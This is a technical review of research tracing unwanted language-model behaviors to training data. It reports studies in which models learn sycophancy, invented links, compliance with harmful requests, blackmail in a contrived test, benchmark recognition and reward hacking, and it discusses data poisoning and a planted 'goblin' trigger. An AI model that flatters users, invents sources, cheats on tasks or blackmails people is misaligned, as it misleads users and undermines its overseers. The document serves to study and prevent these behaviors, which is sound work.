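Scoring the dataset with the finished probe took about 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or $30 at the researchers' rate. LESS took 128 hours, or $320, and GPT-5-mini cost $500. The claim that the probe costs a tenth as much as the alternatives is based on these figures.

That comparison leaves out the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers from each model to each of the 8,000 requests, both with and without formatting instructions. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers. It had rated 756,000 responses in the preference data for $500, so at the same price per response, scoring these answers would have cost around $2,100. The actual bill was probably lower because refusals are short, but generating the answers also took computing time.

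LESS would also incur this cost because it used the same prompts, but the GPT-5-mini ranking did not need them. For a single investigation, having a language model read the data could be the cheapest option. The probe becomes more attractive if the investigator wants to scan several datasets for the same behavior or can build it from far fewer prompts.

### Tracing the behavior to a source

A developer may find it easier to act on a faulty source than on thousands of separate pairs. The OLMo 2 dataset records which of the 20 models wrote each response, so Xiao and Aranguri could look for the models that contributed most to the behavior. For each model, they calculated

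$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\text{chosen responses by model } k \text{ in the top 3,000 pairs}}{\text{all chosen responses by model } k}$$

Dividing by the total keeps a model from ranking high just because it wrote a lot. If one model wrote 40,000 chosen responses and 400 of them are in the top 3,000, its share is 1 percent. A model with 250 out of 5,000 has a share of 5 percent and ranks higher. The researchers dropped every pair that included a response from any of the four models with the highest shares.

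This produced the 84 percent reduction, the largest in the study, with no statistically significant loss in math. But it probably also removed far more data. If the 20 models contributed equally and each pair had responses from two different models, dropping four models would remove 37 percent of the pairs, or about 139,000. A fair comparison would drop four models picked at random.

The result also depends on how the researchers ranked the pairs. They tried four rankings, and each produced a different set of four models. The 84 percent came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 behavior vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. This variant can detect a pair that closely matches one kind of harmful request but not the average of all of them. Because 84 percent is the best of four results, a repeat would probably give a somewhat lower figure. The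 disagreement between rankings is a more serious problem for an auditor, who could easily have blamed the wrong models.

### Searching for side effects nobody has noticed

Xiao and Aranguri started with a behavior they had already seen, but they also tried to find behaviors without knowing what to look for. They computed behavior vectors for random user prompts and datapoint vectors for random preference pairs, then compared every prompt with every pair and grouped those with similar results. Some groups reflected changes in formatting, and one reflected longer greetings.

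Two other groups contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterward. In one group, the matching training pairs rewarded compliance. In the other, they rewarded refusal, the opposite of what the model learned. The researchers don't claim that this search alone would have led them to the effect of formatting instructions. The search also requires a model that has already gone through DPO, so it can find side effects only after training has caused them.

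Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for side effects before training. They too work at Goodfire, and Aranguri is a co-author. Most of their experiments tune Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the dataset that supplied OLMo 3's preference pairs. They run the SFT model on every pair and use a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into about 65,000 features. If some features are much more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, DPO will probably strengthen what they represent.

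A comparison across the whole dataset would miss behaviors that the pairs reward only in certain contexts. Bhalla and colleagues therefore sort the features into 814 groups whose members tend to be active together, and sort the pairs into 512 clusters by topic. They base the topic clusters on what appears in either response, regardless of which one was chosen, so that the clusters don't already contain the preference they want to measure.

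For pair $i$ and feature group $R_m$, they calculate

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g} > 0.01\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g} > 0.01\}\Big)$$

where $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses on which feature $g$ is active. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the condition in braces is true and zero if it isn't. Suppose a group has ten features, of which four pass the threshold only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response. The pair's score is then 0.3.

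The final measure is the average score within a topic cluster minus the average over all other pairs. The subtraction matters because chosen responses may activate more features just because they are longer. If the average is 0.3 in one cluster and 0.05 elsewhere, the difference is 0.25, so the labels in that cluster favor the concept unusually strongly. To filter out chance results, the researchers split the dataset in half and keep only differences that have the same sign in both halves. An investigator can then read the pairs in the cluster.

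A second analysis groups prompts by subject, then compares the chosen and rejected responses within each group. This can separate pairs that reward refusing dangerous requests from pairs that reward refusing ordinary requests for advice, which look much the same in an analysis of responses alone.

### How well the predictions matched training

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and compared its answers before and after training. A linear fit to the predicted changes in the feature groups explained 90 percent of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). For the analysis that starts from prompts, the $R^2$ was 0.58. Many of its prompt clusters contain only about 0.1 percent of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model much.

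An $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive, but it shows less than it seems to. DPO makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones, so we should already expect features that separate the two to change in the predicted direction. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figure doesn't show how well the method predicts behavior on other prompts. Common changes in style can produce a high $R^2$ even if the method mispredicts some rare, dangerous behavior.

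Goodfire's own account of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports the 0.9 but not the 0.58. Yet most of the strange behaviors it describes came from the less accurate analysis, which starts from prompts.

### What turned up in Dolci

The analysis of responses found many pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, often presented as part of a story or a hypothetical scenario. The chosen response answers within the fiction, while the rejected response refuses. After DPO, the model also complied with new unsafe requests in fictional settings and scored worse on standard safety tests. This is much like the problem in OLMo 2, which a different method had found in a different dataset.

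The safety problem appeared in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including a Llama model trained on Tulu 3, an older Ai2 dataset. However, the models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, so much of the change was a general drop in refusals, which a developer might partly want.

The analysis of prompts found narrower problems. Some pairs favor responses full of links when a user asks for resources on a sensitive topic. Training on these pairs led the model to add more links to such answers, which made them look well sourced, but when the researchers checked the links, almost all were invented.

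Other pairs reward praise for nonsensical or pseudo-profound ideas about physics. The model answered these prompts neutrally before DPO but praised the user afterward. General tests of sycophancy showed little change, because the model already scored high on them before DPO. By contrast, sycophantic agreement doubled in OLMo 3 7B, as described earlier, but the starting models and the tests also differed.

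The oddest cluster is fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The chosen responses describe the scene in detail, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. After DPO, the model readily wrote these stories. This is the best example of what reading the dataset through features can add to ordinary evaluation, because a developer would be unlikely to think of testing for it.

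### Goblins and outside checks

Bhalla and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They replaced 13,680 pairs, about 5 percent of Dolci, with pairs whose chosen response repeatedly mentioned goblins and whose rejected response answered normally. They also rewrote about 5 percent of the SFT responses to mention goblins, because a behavior that the model almost never shows is hard to strengthen with DPO. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Changes to the training procedure greatly reduced these mentions.

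Goodfire presents the goblin test as proof that the method can find and fix a fault. The test is good evidence that the method can fix a fault but weak evidence that it can find one, because the researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples of goblin text and so chose in advance what it would detect. A word like "goblin" is also much easier to detect than misplaced praise, and the detector made no errors on the test examples.

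Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the techniques into Silico, its platform for designing models. Its account of the research includes an invitation to sign up. In the OLMo 2 study, the same researchers proposed the probe and set up the rival methods, which they may have tuned less carefully.

On the other hand, the data, models and training recipes are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments. Ai2 (2026) says this openness made the work possible, because Goodfire could change one part of the training pipeline and compare the result with the official model. Ai2 has reasons to promote open models, but little to gain from an account of its dataset's faults. Researchers outside Goodfire are working on the same problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces TURF, a tool that matches unintended behaviors to the training data behind them.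 In one of the paper's examples, a feature of the prompt causes a model to rebut a statement even if it has learned that the statement is true.

### Faults that retraining only partly removed

Once they had found a fault, Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to keep the model from learning it. They filtered out whole pairs or single tokens, shifted the model's activations during training, or added a prompt asking for the unwanted behavior, so that the model would have less reason to adopt it as a general habit. Another method, reward shaping, changes the loss. For DPO, the idea amounts to

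$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \lambda\,[s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)]\big)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a pair has a margin of zero, and its chosen response scores 3 points higher on the concept. With $\lambda = 1$, the factor that scales the pair's push falls from 0.5 to 0.047. The pair remains in the dataset but has less than a tenth of its former effect. If the rejected response shows the concept more strongly, the pair's push grows instead.

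For safety, reward shaping was the most consistent method across the four models. It increased refusals of harmful requests without a similar increase in refusals of harmless ones, and it kept most of the general improvement from DPO. But it doesn't show which pairs caused the behavior, because it changes the weight of every pair that involves the concept. Only filtering tests whether a particular set of pairs was the cause.

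Correcting one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually also unintentionally reduced others, such as tables and emoji. The researchers could measure this reliably by searching the answers for the relevant characters. Sparse-autoencoder features were more selective than the other detectors but removed less of the targeted habit. An attribution method that uses a probe could also fail to separate related habits, so the pairs it lists as teaching bold text may actually teach heavy formatting.

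The narrow faults were the hardest to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce the invented links, the praise for nonsense physics, the fan fiction, and a tendency to recognize which benchmark a question came from. Even with the best method for each fault, only the invented links showed a statistically significant reduction, and the model still invented more of them than it had before DPO.

Finding the right preference pairs may not be enough to prevent a behavior. In the fan fiction case, the researchers searched for matching text and removed the pairs they found, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data. The model had probably already learned to write them during SFT, and other preference pairs that reward related kinds of writing may have been enough to make it more willing to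 do so.

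## Behaviors that removing examples does not remove

The probe that traced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 failed on sycophancy in OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, published in August 2026, reports that removing up to 60,000 of the pairs the probe ranked highest, nearly a quarter of the dataset, did not reduce how often the retrained model gave in to users. The researchers had the full dataset and the models from before and after DPO, so missing records do not explain the failure.

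### How neutral pairs can raise sycophancy

The study measures sycophantic agreement in two-turn conversations. The model answers a multiple-choice factual question, and the user then objects, for instance by asking whether it is sure or demanding that it admit its mistake. The study uses 11 such objections and 1,000 questions that every model tested had answered correctly. The sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model gives up its correct answer. For OLMo 3 7B, this rate rose from 12 percent after SFT to 32 percent after DPO.

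Almost nothing in the preference data looks like these conversations. Only 4 percent of the pairs have more than one turn, and a keyword search followed by a judge model found just 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact. In those 11, both responses do what the user asks, and the chosen one is better written. A judge model also rated how strongly each response in the dataset endorsed the user's position, and the chosen responses scored very slightly lower on average. When only one response endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for true premises. These results weaken the explanation suggested earlier, that OLMo 3 learned to agree too readily from pairs in which agreement was appropriate.

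The two responses in a pair do come from different models. On the sycophancy test, Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses in the unjudged half of the data, gave in 13.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones.

To see why this could matter, suppose that model $C$ writes all the chosen responses and model $R$ all the rejected ones. Given two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

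$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of $\ln(p_C/p_R)$. The labels therefore reward anything that $C$ writes more often than $R$, whether or not it makes the response better.

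Suppose $C$ uses some deferential phrase in 2 percent of its responses and $R$ in 1 percent. In 97 percent of the pairs, neither response contains the phrase. When only one does, it is the rejected response a third of the time, so a reader would see no pattern. Yet, other things being equal, a response with the phrase earns a reward about 0.7 higher than one without it. The formula applies to the prompts in the dataset, which almost never include users who object. It doesn't explain why a habit learned on those prompts carries over to such users.

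The researchers tested the idea by having pairs of models from three families write new responses to the same prompts, then running DPO on each set. Across 15 trained models, the log ratio of the two writing models' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training on the original Qwen pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 38 percent. Reversing all their labels lowered it to 0.6 percent but also cut the model's accuracy on the full question set from 57.7 to 39.3 percent.

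Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so it is hard to tell which difference the trained model learns. A few combinations in which the smaller model is more sycophantic help separate the two. OLMo 2 7B is more sycophantic than OLMo 2 32B, and preferring the smaller model's responses produced a sycophancy rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for the reverse. But Qwen3-4B is also slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B, and preferring its responses lowered the rate from 12.5 to 6.6 percent. The measured sycophancy of the models that wrote the responses is probably only part of what the trained model learns from the pairs.

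Another test used Tülu 3 8B, an older Ai2 model whose sycophancy rate had fallen from 11.4 to 7.0 percent during its official DPO stage. When the researchers repeated DPO with the same prompts but new responses from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0 percent, so the prompts alone evidently did not cause the increase.

The comparison between chosen and rejected responses matters too. Six other preference losses raised OLMo 3's sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half the increase.

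People are generally poor at predicting such effects from the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) searched for SFT datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. Machine learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets predicted a behavior correctly in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A frontier language model reached 86 percent, so the examples contain usable clues.

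### Why filtering the pairs failed

The sycophancy researchers built their probe as Xiao and Aranguri did, using answers to the test questions. They also tried logit-linear selection with a prompt telling the model that it yields to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 points compared with training on a random 25,000. With OLMo 3's own training settings, there was no difference. The same selection worked on Tulu 2.5, another preference dataset, which suggests that the Qwen pairs differ little in how much each contributes to sycophancy.

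DPO on random subsets of the Qwen pairs gives a more direct picture.

| Random pairs used for DPO | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All 125,000 | 38.1% |

Training on a random 75,000 pairs is enough to match the official DPO model, which Ai2 trained on 260,000. If every pair contributed equally, removing pairs by any ranking would work no better than removing them at random, and cutting the data from 100,000 pairs to 50,000 would lower the rate by only about 6 points.

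The table also shows that the filter's failure is weak evidence about the probe's quality. Removing 60,000 pairs from the full dataset leaves at least 65,000 of the Qwen pairs, enough to produce most of the effect. We would expect the filter to fail if the cause is diffuse, but it could also have failed because the probe was poor. A direction learned from single-letter test answers may not pick out the relevant habits in ordinary, full-length responses.

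All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The test covers only factual quizzes, so the same mechanism may not explain flattery about a user's poem.

### Labels, rubrics and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the sources of sycophancy in human preference labels, the grading rubrics of judge models, and what a prompt reveals about the user. They examined the labels but did not train a model on them, so their study is not evidence that sycophancy has a diffuse cause.

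The labels' bias toward agreeable responses appears uneven. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favor of the more agreeable response was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. A developer could try to rebalance a bias that is concentrated in certain kinds of claims, but whether that would make a trained model less sycophantic is untested.

The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. For each value, they had a language model write one rubric that emphasized it and one that emphasized its opposite. The rubric emphasizing social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections" even when the user was wrong. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with each rubric. The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the emphasizing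 rubrics and 36.9 percent with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the emphasizing rubric for all 20 values. Twenty randomly chosen values gave mixed results. The effect is small, but it comes from a few sentences of instructions to a judge, which a ranking of training examples would not include.

Placing a short description of the user directly before the question had the largest effect and required no training. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Before searching the training data, it therefore makes sense to check whether a reported misbehavior persists without the user's profile.

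### Filtering seven behaviors out of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee tested filtering on seven behaviors in July 2026. They trained with supervised fine-tuning, so their examples have no rejected responses and the results may not carry over to DPO.

To make repeated training practical, they built a reduced version of OLMo 3 7B's SFT stage. They started from the model after mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on 100 billion tokens of mostly math, code, instructions and reasoning, and trained an adapter on 25,000 examples, about 1 percent of the SFT data for OLMo 3's reasoning version.

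The behaviors were using bold text and other formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, leaning toward the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each one, a judge model scored answers to 100 questions.

Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples with four methods. One was EK-FAC, a gradient method. Two used activations: a probe that separated synthetic responses with and without the behavior, and a method that compared how training had shifted the model's activations on each example and on the test questions. In the fourth, a language model rated every example. Rosser and Lee then removed the top 10 percent of each ranking, and in a second round the top 25 percent, retrained the model, and compared the results with random removal.

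Only refusal responded clearly to removing examples. For most of the other behaviors, no method did better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contain the word "valid" along with a word such as "feelings", but removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model tell users that their feelings were valid any less often. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks only because retraining had largely failed. Rosser and Lee noticed that the retrained model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behavior as well. A removal test should therefore also check that the new model is still a competent assistant.

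They then edited the data directly by deleting the double asterisks that mark bold text. The retrained model used bold text just as often. Inaccurate scores can't explain this, because finding the asterisks doesn't require an attribution method. But the deletion left headings and lists in place, and Bhalla and colleagues found that formatting habits tend to change together. Repeating the experiment with all formatting removed would be a better test.

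Training on coding problems alone brought back most of the behaviors, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold text and validating feelings were less pronounced, and refusal did not increase. Refusal returned when Rosser and Lee added the quarter of the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Removing such examples had also reduced refusal, so there is good evidence that they cause it.

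### A control with a known cause

Rosser and Lee also checked their methods on a dataset where they knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to remove 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

| Method | Financial examples among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
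| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work when the cause is as visible as it was in the control, where half of the data was bad and anyone reading it could recognize the bad half. This makes inaccurate scores a less likely explanation for the main result. It doesn't rule them out, because no one knows what an example that teaches a model to present both sides looks like, and it may be a piece of code.

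EK-FAC did poorly even here. With 800 answers per model, its advantage over random removal is about the size of the sampling error, so its failure on the seven behaviors is weak evidence about what caused them. EK-FAC removed more financial examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, perhaps because some bad examples have more influence than others, or because training runs vary.

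### Three explanations for a failed removal

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Many examples may each contribute slightly to the behavior, or the model may already have had an assistant persona, a character with a set of traits, which training merely brought out. A third possibility is that a small group of examples is responsible but the scores failed to identify them. All three explanations predict that removing the top-ranked examples will do no more than removing random ones, so repeating that test can't distinguish them. They make different predictions about other experiments.

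| Explanation | Before training | After training on unrelated data | After removing some other group of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse cause | The behavior is rare, whatever the prompt | It stays rare | No small group makes much difference |
| Existing persona | A suitable prompt brings it out | It appears | No group makes much difference |
| Inaccurate scores | It is rare, whatever the prompt | It stays rare | The right group makes a large difference |

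We can check the first two columns without attribution scores, and for most of the seven behaviors they favor the persona explanation. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent after the reduced SFT, so there were few chances to see how it would behave as an assistant. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", every behavior except refusal moved toward the fine-tuned model's level, and some reached it. When they cut off the fine-tuned model's responses just before a behavior appeared and let the mid-trained model continue, it continued in the same way for most behaviors.

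Refusal and validating feelings were the exceptions, so the model seems to have learned them during SFT. Filtering worked for refusal but not for validating feelings, which is therefore more likely to have a diffuse cause or inaccurate scores.

If mid-training supplied the persona, filtering should work better on a model without it. Rosser and Lee repeated the filtering for two behaviors, starting from the model before mid-training and training four times as long. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10 percent of the examples. This fits the persona explanation, but two behaviors are limited evidence.

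Other experiments also show that a model can have a harmful persona before fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens sparse-autoencoder features linked to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. When they strengthened one such feature by hand in a version of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned only on good advice, 62 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. But fine-tuning on the web documents that most activated these features did not reliably cause misalignment. An investigator who knows which persona is responsible may therefore still not find records worth removing.

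Removing examples also can't reduce a misbehavior below its rate before training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a filter that identified exactly which training examples contained reward hacking, or cheating on the task. After training on the remaining examples, the model still cheated about 30 percent of the time when a prompt encouraged it, the same rate as before training.

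Sycophancy in OLMo 3 probably has more than one of these causes. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5 percent of the time, and DPO barely changed that. DPO raised the rate from 12 to 32 percent only when the user objected without naming an alternative. The model had a strong tendency to yield before it saw any preference pairs, as the persona explanation predicts. But DPO raised or lowered the 12 percent rate depending on which models had written the responses, which the persona explanation does not predict. The rate also rose steadily with more random pairs, which suggests that the increase from DPO has a diffuse cause.

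An add-back test, like the one for refusal, is the best way to check the scores. An investigator adds the flagged examples to data that don't produce the behavior, and compares the result with adding random examples from the same dataset. If the flagged examples teach the behavior much faster, the scores were right and removal failed because other examples could also teach it. If they do no better than random ones, either the scores are wrong or the examples hardly differ. Removing whole groups, such as all responses by one model or on one topic, could then reveal a cause the scores missed. The investigator could also plant a few hundred examples as subtle as the suspected ones and check whether the method finds them.

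### Replacing responses instead of removing them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, compares removing examples with replacing their responses. Google DeepMind had found in an earlier post that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT behave much like the finished models on safety tests, so SFT data was an obvious place to intervene.

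The researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. The model trained on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted that the year was really 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The model trained on OLMo's original responses to the same prompts did neither, so pretraining alone had not determined these behaviors. A third behavior, expressing distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on which responses the model was trained on.

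They then looked for the prompts behind the confusion about dates. In 734 of the 10,000, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using OLMo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion, but dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail, using 540 prompts that involved role-play. Google DeepMind suggests that when the examples are removed, the model still learns the behavior from related behavior elsewhere in the data. Replacing the responses keeps the prompts and teaches the model a different way to respond to them.

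*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to select 2.5 percent of an SFT dataset, then deleted, upweighted or rewrote the selected examples. The main test was whether four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters would decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deletion and upweighting had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way. Rewriting the responses changed the behavior in the intended direction, and more strongly than rewriting random examples did. These results also bear on the accuracy of influence scores.

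The experiment was repeated with refusals in OLMo 2 7B. On HarmBench, a safety benchmark, the model scored 0.84 with the original data and 0.83 after the examples that supposedly supported refusal most were deleted. Rewriting those examples to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.42, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63. On another benchmark, rewriting random examples worked about as well. The HarmBench result shows that the scores used to choose the examples contain some information that a deletion test would miss. But a rewritten example trains the model on something new, so its effect doesn't show that the original response caused the behavior.

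Replacing a few responses may not be enough. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models trained on synthetic records of an AI agent at work remained more misaligned even after the researchers removed every harmful action. Generating harmless records from the start did reduce the misalignment. For preference pairs, the closest equivalent is to have different models write the responses. The sycophancy researchers recommend choosing models with similar sycophancy rates, or letting a judge select from a large pool of models, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3.

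## From the reward model to the policy in reinforcement learning

Most retraining results so far come from SFT or DPO, where the model trains directly on the suspect examples. In RLHF, the preference pairs affect reinforcement learning only through the reward model's scores for rollouts, the responses the policy generates during training.

Suppose a labeler prefers a flattering response to an honest one. Training the reward model on that pair slightly raises its scores for flattering rollouts, so the next update makes the policy more likely to produce them. The following round then contains more flattery to reinforce. Removing the pair would therefore change which rollouts the policy generates as well as how they score. Influence functions estimate the effect of changing one example's weight while the other training data stay the same. That condition holds for the reward model's preference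 pairs but not for the policy's rollouts.

### How a change in reward changes the policy

The influence function covers the step from pair to reward. Removing pair $z$ moves the reward model's parameters by about $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$, so the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes by

$$\delta r(x,y) \approx \nabla r_\phi(x,y)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z$$

For the step from reward to policy, we can use the optimal policy described at the start, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Taking logarithms gives

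$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The starting model doesn't depend on the reward, so only the last two terms change. Differentiating $\log Z(x)$ weights each response's change in reward by its probability under $\pi^*$, which gives the average change over the policy's own responses, divided by $\beta$. The result is

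$$\delta\log\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\delta r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[\delta r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

A response becomes more likely only if its reward rises by more than the average, so raising every reward by the same amount has no effect.

For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy has three possible responses to a prompt. Removing a certain pair changes their rewards as shown below, for an average change of 0.036.

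| Response | Probability before | Change in reward | Estimated change in log-probability | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 30% | +0.02 | −0.16 | 25.2% |
| Honest | 60% | +0.05 | +0.14 | 68.0% |
| Evasive | 10% | 0 | −0.36 | 6.9% |

Removing the pair raises the reward for flattery, yet the policy flatters less because the reward for honesty rises more. An investigator who used the flattering response's reward as the query would wrongly conclude that the pair was reducing flattery.

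The same formula gives a better query. If the policy shows a behavior with probability $p$ on some prompt, the change in that probability is

$$\delta p = \frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\Big(\overline{\delta r}_{\text{with}} - \overline{\delta r}_{\text{without}}\Big)$$

where the two averages cover the policy's responses with and without the behavior. An investigator could sample responses from the trained policy, have a judge sort them, and use the difference in average reward as the query. An ordinary influence calculation on the reward model would then estimate each pair's effect on the ideal policy.

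The factor $p(1-p)$ means the same fault in the reward model can change the policy a lot on one prompt and hardly at all on another. If the reward gap grows by 0.04 and $\beta = 0.1$, a behavior that appears in half the responses becomes 10 percentage points more common, while one that appears in 1 percent of responses gains only 0.4 points.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how a bias shared by many labels affects the reward model and then the policy. If a fifth of the judgments become 15 percentage points more favorable to one kind of response, the overall preference for it rises from 50 to 53 percent, and the reward gap grows by about 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds that the optimal policy gives that kind of response more than triple. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in a real RLHF system.

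For larger changes, the average reward can be misleading. Shapira and colleagues prove that the optimal policy shows a behavior more often than the starting policy exactly when the behavior has a positive covariance with $\exp(r/\beta)$ among the starting policy's responses. Because the exponential gives very high rewards extra weight, a few flattering responses with exceptionally high scores can make flattery more common even if flattering responses score lower on average.

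They also tested whether the reward gap predicts if sycophancy will rise or fall. For each prompt, they generated several responses with an instruction-tuned model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As they generated more responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the reward affects behavior, although selecting finished responses, unlike reinforcement learning, doesn't change the policy's weights.

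### Why training stops short of the optimum

The formula assumes that the policy can adjust its probabilities for each prompt separately and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. A real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to flatter poets may also change how it answers programmers. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, and common algorithms restrict how much the policy can change in each one.

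Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy generates. Suppose a response has a one-in-a-million chance under the starting policy, and its reward is 1 point higher than that of every other response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would give it a probability of about 2 percent. But 100,000 samples from the starting policy would have only a 10 percent chance of containing it. The formula could therefore predict a behavior that the policy never produces during training.

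*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) similarly points out that the effect of flipped labels on the reward model's gradient has a simple form, but their effect on the final policy also depends on the optimizer, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the kinds of policy the network can represent. The paper therefore does not extend its guarantees for a simple form of DPO to RLHF.

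### The missing study

No published method appears to score individual preference pairs by their effect on a policy trained with reinforcement learning and then check the scores by retraining both the reward model and the policy. Min and colleagues trace effects only as far as the reward model's validation loss. Shapira and colleagues follow a bias through both the reward model and the policy, but they analyze labelers' overall preferences rather than individual pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained policies with poisoned reward models, but measured the combined effect of all the poisoned pairs.

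The closest work studies the opposite direction, from the policy to the reward model. In iterative RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses influence functions to describe how the policy's responses change the next reward model. It shows that a policy can exploit a reward model's errors and produce training data that strengthen them. Its proposed penalty, based on a TracIn approximation, prevented this in tests with Llama 3.2 1B. In such a pipeline, removing an early preference pair would also change which pairs the developers collected later.

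The mathematics for joining the two stages exists. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) treats training the policy as a problem nested inside fitting the reward. It uses this structure to learn a better reward, not to trace a behavior back to the labels as an investigator would. Researchers have also applied influence estimates to reinforcement learning without preference pairs. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) uses them to select data for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and describes this use of influence functions as an open question.

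### Keeping the later rollouts or generating new ones

To find out what one early flattering rollout contributed, an investigator can repeat training without it but keep every later rollout, which *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) calls replay. Alternatively, the investigator can let the policy trained without it generate its own later rollouts. If the early rollout led to hundreds of others like it, replay leaves those in the training data, so the early rollout can look unimportant.

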